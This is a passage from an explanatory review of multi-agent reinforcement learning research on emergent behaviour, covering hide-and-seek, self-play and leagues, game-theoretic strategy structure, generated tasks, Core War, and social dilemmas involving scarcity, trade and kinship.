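The hide-and-seek agents used tools in the behavioural sense, but this alone doesn't show that they understood what a ramp is for. They had hundreds of millions of games to adapt to one kind of task. The computer scientist Marc Toussaint raised this problem with Quanta Magazine, asking whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to a single niche or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. OpenAI's five transfer tests, which had mixed results, addressed that question more directly.

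### The amount of experience required

In the run that Baker and colleagues used to study scale, the standard model reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games, somewhat more than the 110 million in their account of the phases. At 240 steps a game, 132.3 million games is about 31.7 billion steps. Many simulations ran at once, so the model reached this stage in only 34 hours, at about 260,000 steps a second.

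Training depended critically on batch size, the amount of experience the system collects before it updates the policy. The standard batch contained 64,000 segments of ten steps each. Batches half that size needed about as many games but more time. With 16,000 or 8,000 segments, training never reached ramp defence within what OpenAI's web account calls "the allotted number of episodes", so it may have been very slow rather than permanently stuck. One likely reason small batches did worse is that early successes with a ramp are rare. A small batch may contain hardly any, and chance events in a few games can then outweigh them.

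Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the experiment with new training software and the same game settings, model and learning method. Their agents went through the phases as far as ramp defence, up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. The other training systems they tried could not handle batches large enough to reproduce the result. This confirmation is useful, but it does not extend to surfing and is not wholly independent, since Yi Wu took part in both projects.

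Baker and colleagues also found that fewer phases appeared when they made the arena less random. Sometimes the hiders settled for a simpler strategy, such as running away with a box as a shield. Variation probably gives agents more lucky starts. For example, if a ramp starts beside a wall, a seeker can discover climbing before it has learned to move the ramp. Smaller design choices also mattered, as agents needed far more experience to learn if each had its own locks, which its teammates could not undo, or if the arena had too few long boxes.

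Large teams do not seem to be necessary, at least for the earlier phases. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a smaller version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp in a single room, and games lasted 80 steps. Four phases still appeared, up to ramp defence. But team size affects what the hiders can do before the seekers are released. Two hiders can close a door and remove a ramp at the same time, while a single hider has to do these jobs in turn.

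Agents that start with general knowledge need far fewer games. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave a similar game to agents based on a pretrained AI model, with one hider and one seeker taking turns. The agents saw the arena through computer-generated images and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviewed its attempts and wrote notes for the next five. Hiders were building shelters within about 20 games, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls within about 50. One seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

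Chi and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare efficiency directly. OpenAI's agents began with random networks and had to discover that a ramp can be climbed, while the later agents had already learned such things from human data. The later experiment also cannot show how much competition contributed, because an agent that knows about ramps and reviews its own failures might well have learned to cross a wall without an opponent.

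### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents would learn similar things without opponents. They used a form of intrinsic motivation, rewarding agents for reaching rarely visited states. In a common version of this method, the nth visit to a state earns 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The agent therefore keeps moving on to less familiar states.

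The researchers had to change the game for this method to have a chance of working. In ordinary hide-and-seek, agents and objects start in random places across the arena, so an agent would meet many new arrangements without doing anything. For the comparison, all the agents and objects started in one quarter of the arena, so the agents had to explore to reach the rest.

The outcome depended on what counted as a state. When only the boxes' positions counted, the agents learned to get around and moved the boxes a lot. As the researchers added details such as the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them less. When the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, box movement fell sharply. Each added detail gave the agents easier ways to find new states. If the arena has 100 squares, a box can be in 100 places. If it can also face eight ways and move at ten speeds,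 there are 8,000 states, and an agent can find new ones by nudging the box on the spot. Once the agent's own position and movement count too, it can find new states without touching the box. Random network distillation, a method designed for such complicated observations, did only slightly better.

Dharna and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the video game Pokémon Red. A programmer, Whidden, rewarded an agent for seeing new screens, and it soon left the starting room. But then it stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden easily fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens, but a person still had to decide which kinds of novelty mattered.

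OpenAI concluded that competition would be better than curiosity at producing skills relevant to people as environments grew more complex. The hide-and-seek agents built recognisable shelters, while the curious agents moved objects about in a "seemingly undirected" manner. This reading is reasonable, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because the curious agents had nobody to hide from and so no use for a shelter. The amount of movement is also a crude measure, since a hider that locks a box quickly and leaves it alone may be playing well. The experiment supports the claim that rivals give learning a direction, but it doesn't show that curious agents learned less about how objects behave.

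A curriculum aimed at a known skill can be much faster than either method. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) used a program to choose training tasks for a lone seeker that had to use a ramp to reach a stationary hider in a room. After 25 million steps, the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time. OpenAI's seekers took about 100 million games, or 24 billion steps, to start using ramps. The thousandfold difference is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the lone seeker had a far easier problem, with only one ramp and a hider that never moved. Its designers also had to know in advance that ramp use was worth teaching, whereas OpenAI's seekers discovered it by playing the game.

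### The limits of the arena

Some researchers saw little new in the result. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that he was sceptical of its usefulness and saw no groundbreaking methods, since AI systems had already found new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. Baker and colleagues themselves say that their learning method was standard. Their contribution was a game with very simple rules in which the agents learned to use objects in ways that were not directly rewarded.

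They also called the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and thought that agents in this arena would probably not get beyond the six phases. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, only they can undo the locks, so the seekers have nothing left to move. A bigger arena would not necessarily help. When Mei and colleagues doubled its size, ramp defence took almost twice as long to appear with the same computing power, because the agents had to search more ground in the same time.

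Danny Lange, a computer scientist at the video game company Unity Technologies, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether such agents would one day invent a ladder. The hide-and-seek agents could not have done so, however long they trained, because they had no way to cut or join objects in the arena. The closest they came was box surfing, in which the seekers used a ramp they could no longer move to climb onto a box.

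## Do competing agents go on inventing, or do they stop?

The hide-and-seek agents stopped inventing after six phases. Other researchers, before and since, have given competing agents changeable bodies, bigger games, more varied opponents and a steady supply of new tasks. Agents improved in all these settings. It is harder to tell whether they kept inventing, because an agent can win more often by getting better at what it already does.

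### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims described an early contest between evolving virtual creatures in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*. Each creature had a body made of jointed blocks and a small network that controlled it. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube, and each was scored on how much closer it finished to the cube than its rival did. High scorers were copied into the next generation with changes to their bodies and networks. Some lineages evolved arms that closed around the cube, and others evolved to shove the rival away from it.

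Sims's creatures changed through evolution, not through reinforcement learning during their lives, but their challenges did come from rivals. Each score compared two creatures of the same period, so the scores alone could not show whether later generations would have beaten earlier ones. *CompetEvo* (2024) combines evolution with reinforcement learning. Its simulated wrestlers and racers adjust the length and thickness of their limbs while they learn to compete, although Sims's creatures could also evolve entirely new parts.

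In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained agents with fixed bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints, in simple contests that included sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner received a reward of 1,000 and the loser −1,000. A beginner that cannot stand will almost never win, so at first the agents were also rewarded for basics such as staying upright. The researchers phased out this extra reward over roughly the first 10–15% of training. Agents that received it throughout training did worse, and in sumo they learned only to stand near the middle of the ring.

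The agents went on to learn more elaborate moves that nobody had rewarded. Humanoid wrestlers learned a stable fighting stance and knocked rivals over with their heads. In one run a wrestler learned to charge, and its rival learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting.

Some of this skill transferred. The researchers put a trained wrestler alone in a simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and counted the steps before it fell or left the ring, up to 500. In the weakest wind it lasted 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95. The comparison favours the wrestler, since learning to walk gives an agent little practice at being pushed, but it shows that competition taught balance that was useful without an opponent.

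### How self-play forgets

Sumo also shows how an agent can lose a skill. Suppose a wrestler's rival always charges:

1. The wrestler learns to step aside, and charging stops working.
2. The rival learns to push slowly instead.
3. Stepping aside now earns nothing. Training adjusts the wrestler's network for pushing matches, and because the same parameters produce both behaviours, the sidestep deteriorates.
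4. A charge would work again, so the rival relearns it, and the wrestler has to relearn the sidestep.

This cycle is worse than the one in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can return to an old move at once, because the agents need more training each time they go round it.

The remedy is to save old versions of the opponent and keep playing them. If a fifth of the saved versions are chargers, a fifth of the games still reward the sidestep, and the wrestler has to find a policy that copes with both chargers and pushers. Bansal and colleagues tested how far back the pool should go. An agent facing version 1,000 of its opponent might meet only that version, or a random one from the newest fifth, the newest half or the whole history. They then set agents trained in these four ways against one another at sumo:

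| Training opponents | Average win rate, humanoid | Average win rate, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the opponent's latest version gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant. The best pool of opponents differed between the two bodies, perhaps because an untrained humanoid falls over by itself, so its opponent learns nothing, while an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent.

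However, saved copies of one opponent may all share its habits. After long training, agents did well against their usual opponent but poorly against opponents from other runs. The researchers therefore trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of the others. Humanoids trained this way clearly beat those trained by ordinary self-play. Ants gained little, possibly because ants from different runs behaved similarly.

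### Thirty agents and a league

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained together to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The agents saw only the pixels and points that a human player would see, and they played each game on a newly generated map. A matchmaking program chose teammates and opponents of similar skill, so the result was uncertain and an agent could not rely on one partner's habits.

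A win or loss after five minutes gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward, which gave different weights to 13 events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning changed the agent's policy to earn more of this reward. A slower process, modelled on evolution, selected internal rewards that led to wins. It replaced agents that seldom won with copies of agents that often did, and made changes to the copies, including to their reward weights.

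Training lasted 450,000 games. On maps neither side had seen before, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people experienced in such games. After practising for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games.

The agents found tactics that human players already use, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. They also mostly abandoned one tactic, following a teammate who was carrying the flag, after it had become common midway through training. Defence of the home base became more common towards the end. An agent that replaces a tactic with a better one has improved, but it does not necessarily have more tactics than before. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population of agents diverse among the method's limitations. Some of the new situations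 the agents faced came from rivals and teammates, and some came from the program that generated the maps.

DeepMind's AlphaStar added opponents with special jobs. It played StarCraft II, in which players run an economy and an army at the same time. Its agents began by imitating human games and then trained in a "league" that also contained frozen copies of earlier agents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of learner:

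- Main agents trained against themselves and all the frozen players, and had to become good all-round players.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, so they could specialise in one weakness.
- League exploiters trained against all the frozen players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Suppose a main agent defends badly against an early attack. A main exploiter can specialize in that attack because it only has to beat the main agents. Once a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agents meet the attack regularly and learn to stop it. The training program could then reset the exploiter to its starting point, an imitator of human play, so that it can look for another weakness. Ordinary self-play might miss such an attack, because an agent that relied on it would lose to most other opponents.

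*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially rated players with each of the game's three races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. Other agents posed most of its challenges, but people chose the exploiters' roles and supplied the first strategies. The result is therefore good evidence that a varied league produces strong players, but weaker evidence that rivals would divide up roles this way on their own.

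### Why a rising win rate is not enough

A win rate depends on the opponent. In self-play it stays near 50% however much both sides improve. An agent can beat its previous version every time and still go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Against a fixed set of opponents, the win rate can rise only to 100%, and the agent may get there without any new ideas. The win rate alone also could not show how much of the agents' advantage over people in capture the flag came from better aim. The agents hit their targets 80% of the time and people 48%. When the researchers cut the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people, so aim was only part of their advantage.

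Researchers have more direct ways to measure parts of open-endedness:

- They can test agents on opponents or tasks that were absent from training, which shows whether a skill is more than a trick against familiar rivals.
- They can count trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which shows how much of the apparent progress is circular.
- They can count distinct strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues count only differences that affect results, and give no credit to agents that "lose in new and surprising ways".
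- They can track how much behaviour changes from one round of training to the next, which should not dwindle to nothing.

None of these shows whether new abilities are also more complex, and researchers still tend to judge that by watching the agents. A finite experiment can show whether invention has slowed so far, but it cannot prove that invention will continue forever.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how the variety of strategies changes with skill. They imagined stacking a game's strategies by strength, with each layer as wide as the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. They argued that for the games people like to play, the stack looks like a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies are so bad that they lose to everything. The middle is wide because a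 mediocre player's results depend heavily on which player's style counters the other's. The stack narrows again near the top, where skill matters more than style.

The middle is very wide. Suppose each player uses its opening moves to signal which strategy it is playing, reads the opponent's signal, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a list agreed in advance. The list can contain any set of results, including a cycle in which strategy 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and so on until 1 beats the last. The length of the cycle depends only on how many different signals the players can exchange before the result is settled. In noughts and crosses that number is 47. In Go, half the board has room for about 1,000 bits of information, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies, but they show that an agent could go on meeting different opponents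 almost for ever without getting any better.

To look for the shape in real games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies per game, mostly from programs that searched different distances ahead. They found the mixture of strategies that no other could exploit, called its members the top layer, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. Nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, showed the spinning top. The sample is a possible weakness, because programs that search deeply may be more alike than strong players in general. For StarCraft, the strategies came from AlphaStar's own training. However, *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, on an online platform.

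The shape helps explain why pools of opponents work. If a pool contains only rock, paper counts as an improvement. If it contains rock, paper and scissors, a newcomer that beats all three must come from a higher layer. In the researchers' simulations, small pools went round in cycles, while pools above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every game. An agent that begins by imitating people, as AlphaStar did, starts in a higher layer and should need a smaller pool.

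This narrowing counts against an endless arms race. As two players approach the tip, each has fewer distinct problems to set the other, and in a finite game there is eventually no better strategy left to find. But we can't tell from the width of a layer how many layers there are. Go has far more than noughts and crosses, and an agent might invent a great deal before reaching the tip. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rely on this result for their view that arms races are limited, which is fair as long as it allows for long ones.

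One exception is Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. The layers in this game keep getting wider as play improves, but much of the added variety is rearrangement. If sending 5, 3 and 2 is a good plan, so is sending 2, 5 and 3, and a player who wants to be unpredictable has to use every order. Variety can therefore keep growing without new abilities. The spinning-top results also cover only two-player zero-sum games, so they leave open what happens with more players or when cooperation is beneficial.

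### New tasks from a generator

If there is a limit to what agents can learn from any fixed game, a designer can keep changing the game. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). In its virtual world, XLand, a program generated landscapes, objects and goals, such as holding a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. A filter picked tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent at that point in its training. Agents in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks.

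The team tested the agents on tasks held back from training and examined the full range of scores, because a few easy successes can raise an average. The agents earned some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They also made progress at versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not practised. Their abilities were much broader than those of the hide-and-seek agents. Many of the tasks included other players, so some challenges were social, but most of the novelty came from the generator and the filter.

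Its successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), relied even more on generated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a world with added hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. An agent had several attempts at each task, so it could experiment, remember what happened and do better next time. On unfamiliar tasks, AdA adapted about as quickly as people did. Some tasks had two cooperating players, but the main results did not need a rival. They show that varied tasks can teach an agent to learn quickly, which is evidence against the idea that only other learners can do this. The generator could produce a vast number of combinations, but only from a fixed set of objects, rules and goals.

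In the video-guided curriculum that Pantè and colleagues call an open-ended autocurriculum, the video model does not generate tasks but chooses them from a list of 12 StarCraft maps at ten levels of difficulty. Each curriculum contained 16 tasks. The agents learned to cooperate with their teammates, but the enemy was the game's built-in AI, which does not learn, so no arms race could develop. The novelty came from the list and the model's choices.

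After extra practice on three new maps, agents whose training tasks had been chosen with the video model won 84%, 76% and 53% of their games, while agents whose tasks had been chosen at random won 0%, 59% and 49%. The benefit was large on the first map, moderate on the second and almost zero on the third. These results support the method as a way to choose training tasks, but they do not show that invention continues, since the list of tasks would run out.

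### New rivals written by language models

Another approach is to have a language model write the opponents as computer programs, as Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) did in *Foundation Model Self-Play*. The game was a chase on an endless plane between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn at will. The model received the current programs and the score between them, and wrote new ones until each side had 250. A language model can replace a whole strategy at once, whereas a small change to a neural network usually changes its behaviour only a little.

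The researchers compared four ways of using the model. The first kept a single program on each side and tried to improve it against its opponent. The second collected programs that differed from one another, regardless of how well they played. The third combined these aims by keeping any program unlike those it already had and making every other program compete for a place with the most similar one. The fourth wrote new programs without seeing any results.

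The combined method produced pursuers at least as good as the human-written ones, and evaders as good as the best human-written one. Some of its programs predicted where the opponent would go, and others searched through possible future moves. But the differences between the methods' best players were small enough to be due to chance, and even the version given no results produced strong pursuers. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned the solutions, since they are common in textbooks and public code.

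To measure variety, they converted each program's code into a list of 64 numbers, reduced the list to two, and used those to place the program on a map of 625 squares. Each square kept its best player's score, and the overall score was the average across all squares, with empty ones counted as zero. A method that filled 100 squares with an average score of 0.8 would get 100 × 0.8 / 625 = 0.128, while one that filled 300 squares with an average of 0.5 would get 0.24. The combined method scored highest. This tests invention better than a win rate does, but it compares how the programs are written and not directly what they do, and a map with 625 squares cannot register endless novelty.

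In the methods that took account of performance, results against opponents determined which programs were kept. The ideas in the programs came largely from a language model that had learned them from people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that competition can select among known ideas than that it produces new ones, although Dharna and colleagues speak of open-ended strategy innovation.

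Core War, a programming game from 1984, is less familiar to language models. Small programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction each. A warrior can destroy another by writing a fatal instruction where the other is about to run it. In principle the game's instructions can express any computation, so the game is much less obviously limited than an arena with a few boxes and ramps.

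In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to modify warriors and kept the versions that fought best. They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or drew with only 27.9%. Most had evolved to beat one opponent and lost to most of the others.

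In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against a growing pool of earlier winners, as in self-play against past versions. Over the rounds, the new warriors beat or drew with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in the training. Training against up to ten previous winners instead of one also reduced circling, with 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors trios.

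The same experiment gives some of the best evidence that invention slows down. The warriors' results against the human programs changed less and less from round toround, partly because of the experiment's design. The latest winner is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each new rival changes the challenge less than the one before.

The design does not explain the other finding so easily. Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times from different starting warriors, and the results grew more alike across runs, although the code did not. The warriors seemed to be approaching one general-purpose way of fighting. The researchers compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. It also resembles the narrowing near the tip of the spinning top. But the trend was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. If it kept slowing at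 the same rate, the warriors would need an exponential number of rounds to converge completely.

In this experiment, the problems came from competition between warriors, and the language model generated the variations to try. But each run evolved only one lineage, and the old warriors never adapted to the new ones. The researchers suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared memory, where they could all adapt to one another.

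## What do scarcity, shared resources and kinship add?

Animals in a group have mixed interests, unlike the rivals in hide-and-seek, sumo and Core War. They compete for food, but they can also ruin the supply for everyone by eating too fast, and some of their rivals are relatives. Researchers have built games with these features, in which agents learned to fight, trade, guard territory and help kin. Learning new social behaviour doesn't necessarily make an agent more capable, though. The clearest sign of greater ability would be an agent that trains with others and can then do something by itself that an agent trained alone cannot.

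### Fighting over apples

Being selfish takes a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a group of animals it can take a long series of actions, which an animal may first have to learn. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) apply the usual test for a dilemma to whole policies. Suppose two cooperative agents earn R each and two selfish agents earn P each. When a selfish agent meets a cooperative one, the selfish agent earns T and the cooperative one earns S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and agents have a reason to be selfish, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

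In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits put its rival out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly and where rivals stayed out of the game for longer. Where apples were very plentiful, there were more than an agent could pick even with a rival present, so it had no reason to shoot. The researchers then played policies learned in plenty against policies learned in scarcity. Most of the settings that met the test for a dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

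Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in the apple-picking game but cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues argue that the larger network helped with the harder behaviour in each game, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

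Aiming is a skill, but in Gathering it is useful only against a rival. The experiment shows that scarcity changes how agents treat each other, but gives little evidence that they became more capable in general. Researchers still use such games to test cooperation, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a set of them to run faster.

### A shared orchard

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents left nearby. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of producing an apple if at least five others remained nearby, 5% if three or four did, and 1% if one or two did. If none remained, nothing grew there until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. Reducing the nearby apples from five to two therefore raised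 the average wait for a new apple at an empty spot from 10 steps to 100. Agents again had a beam, which removed any agent it hit for 25 steps.

A single agent learned to harvest without destroying its own supply. Twelve agents together went through three phases:

- For about 900 games they wandered about, learned to head for apples and left plenty to regrow.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
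- After about 1,500 games they began to shoot one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later in times of greater plenty. The total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The apples recovered because shooting kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were eating at any moment, not because the agents had learned restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended. The agents still faced a dilemma after the recovery. Late in training, each agent did better by shooting, whatever the others did, but the group would have earned the most if seven of its members had not shot.

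Some agents also became territorial. When only one of the twelve had a beam, it drove the others out of part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while the others stripped the rest. In another version, every agent had a beam, and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. When there were more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

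Perolat and colleagues point out that agents can become more competent while their rewards fall. They also note that their agents reached a workable outcome without bargaining or reasoning about one another's thoughts, so people may need less sophistication to do this than theorists assume. But the agents ended up harvesting little more than they had by wandering at random. A lone agent had already learned to harvest sustainably, so the new behaviour was mostly social. It did not lead to the further series of challenges arising from the agents' own interactions that was envisaged in the 2019 manifesto, since the third phase just continued.

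### Crowding and trade

Crowding can also be useful in training agents. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow when incomes rise, and Leibo, Perolat and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They ran many copies of a game and called each copy an island. A species was a set of agents that shared one neural network. After each game, the method moved more of a species' members to the islands where they had earned the most reward. The total number of agents stayed fixed, so a population could grow on one island only by shrinking on others. Islands where agents did well became crowded, and a strategy that had worked for a few agents might then stop working.

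The researchers tested this in a game called Clamity. Agents start as swimming larvae in the middle of a map and can settle as clams at any time. A clam cannot move, but its shell grows and filters food, which earns reward until the game ends at step 250. Rich patches of food lie more than ten steps away. For a lone agent, settling one step earlier means one more step of feeding, so training pushes it to settle at once, and it never finds the patches. In a crowd, shells that touch stop feeding, so an agent gains by swimming a little further than its neighbours. If enough agents spread out, some reach the patches.

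The researchers tested the agents alone to find out what they had learned. Agents from the shifting populations swam consistently to the patches once they had discovered them. Agents trained alone never did. Agents trained alone with a reward for curiosity found the patches occasionally but did not keep going back. This is an example of exploration by exploitation, and also a clear case of greater ability, because what the agents learned in a crowd remained useful when they were alone.

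Agents trained in a fixed population of 32 also found the patches, though apparently less reliably, and later forgot them. Crowding itself may have mattered more than changes in population. The map also limits the result, because the designers had arranged it so that moving away from neighbours meant moving towards better food.

In a second game, two kinds of shrub suppressed each other's growth, and agents earned more the longer they kept eating the same kind. Agents that specialized in one kind therefore helped those that specialized in the other, because eating one shrub let the other grow. Four species with separate networks earned more than a single species that shared one network. The gain came from dividing the work, which is an ability of the group more than of any member.

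Agents can also gain from their differences by trading. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes Fruit Market, an environment where five apple farmers and five banana farmers share a map. Apple farmers can harvest a ripe apple tree at once but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the reverse skills and rewards. Each agent can advertise an offer such as "2 apples for 1 banana", with up to three fruits on each side.

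The agents learned to trade early in training and settled on prices that nobody had programmed. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they traded three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, they traded three apples for two bananas.

Merchants appeared in one map layout, where walls separated a region rich in apples from one rich in bananas, and agents in a neutral region between them could trade with both sides. When the neutral region had a quarter of the usual number of trees, half of the agents there began to buy the fruit they were good at growing and sell it on the other side. At the most common prices, a merchant could trade two bananas for six apples on the apple side, then trade those six apples for nine bananas on the banana side. Apple farmers who did this earned 22% more than those who didn't, and banana farmers earned 32% more.

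A merchant had to give up its favourite food now to get more of it later, which is hard for agents to learn. It could also learn this only after others had learned to trade and had set different prices in different places. Growing, trading and carrying goods for profit therefore form a short autocurriculum, with a real gain in skill. But each stage needed favourable conditions:

- Trade relied on fixed roles and a penalty for hunger. The game also swapped the fruit automatically when two nearby offers were compatible. With simpler and more flexible ways of exchanging fruit, the agents did not learn to trade sensibly.
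- Merchants needed both the walls and local scarcity. None appeared when the neutral region had half its usual trees, or when the researchers removed the walls.

### Helping relatives

In the experiments so far, each agent earned reward only for its own success. Natural selection can also favour an animal that helps its relatives, because they carry copies of some of its genes. Under a rule proposed by the biologist William Hamilton, a tendency to help can spread if the recipient's reproductive gain, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's reproductive loss.

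Rosseau and colleagues built this into the reward. Each agent has a list of numbers that stands for its genes, and h is the fraction of positions at which two lists match. Agent i then learns from

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) rⱼ

which is its own reward plus the reward of every other agent j, weighted by similarity. Suppose helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so helping is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to the helper, more than it costs. If they matched in only one place, it would be worth 0.5, and the helper would do better to refuse.

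In one experiment, 64 agents with different genes played prisoner's dilemmas against one another. They could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes. By trial and error, they learned to help opponents that were genetically similar enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule, but none of them helped without an added reward. In another experiment, agents had to treat every opponent alike, but they belonged to communities whose members had identical genes. They helped more when they seldom met outsiders.

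These results follow closely from the formula, because the designers made relatives' success count in training and the agents learned to act on it. In animals, such behaviour has to evolve. The measure of similarity is also cruder than biological relatedness, which counts only the genes that two animals share beyond the average for their population. The experiments changed whom the agents helped but did not test for new abilities.

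The arms race remains a hypothesis in both *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* (2022) and the later version of this work, but Rosseau and colleagues describe a situation that fixed teams cannot produce. If agent A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, B and C may fight while A has an interest in both. A might mediate, or it might side with one of them to stop them from destroying each other.

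### Theft among self-copying programs

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, used no designer-set reward in their main experiments. They began with 16,384 programs, each with 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. The programs do not learn during their lives. The population changes because programs copy themselves over others and random mutations alter single bytes.

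In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy, up to a total of 255, and is paired with another. The two programs join into a loop of 64 bytes that both can read and rewrite. Running an instruction uses one unit of energy. If the programs hold energies E₁ and E₂, the first has a probability of E₁ / (E₁ + E₂) of running the next instruction, so a program with three times its partner's energy runs about three instructions for every one its partner runs. At the end of the round, the loop splits in half, and both halves return to the population with the code and energy they now contain.

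To reproduce, a program has to evolve code that writes its own bytes over its partner's, because no single instruction copies the whole program. An efficient copier needs only 11 bytes, and working copiers emerged from the random code.

The programs can also evolve to use an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of it. A program that steals 16 units gains 12.8, and 3.2 disappear. If copying costs 11 units, one round changes the two programs' energy as follows:

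| | Change for the first program | Change for the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Neither steals | +13 | +13 |
| Only the first steals | +25.8 | −3 |
| Both steal | +9.8 | +9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because stealing brings 12.8 more whatever the partner does, but two programs that steal each other's energy end up worse off than two that don't. In standard models, selfishness usually wins such a game if players meet at random and remember nothing. The programs in the main experiment met at random and remembered nothing, yet stealing stayed rare over six million rounds.

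Jha and colleagues call programs that do not steal while copying themselves "cooperative", but add that "cooperation does not mean harmlessness in general". A cooperative program still reproduces by erasing its partner's code. It spares only the energy, which stays available to whatever program occupies that half of the loop. This is a weaker form of cooperation than grooming or sharing food.

### Why stealing stayed rare

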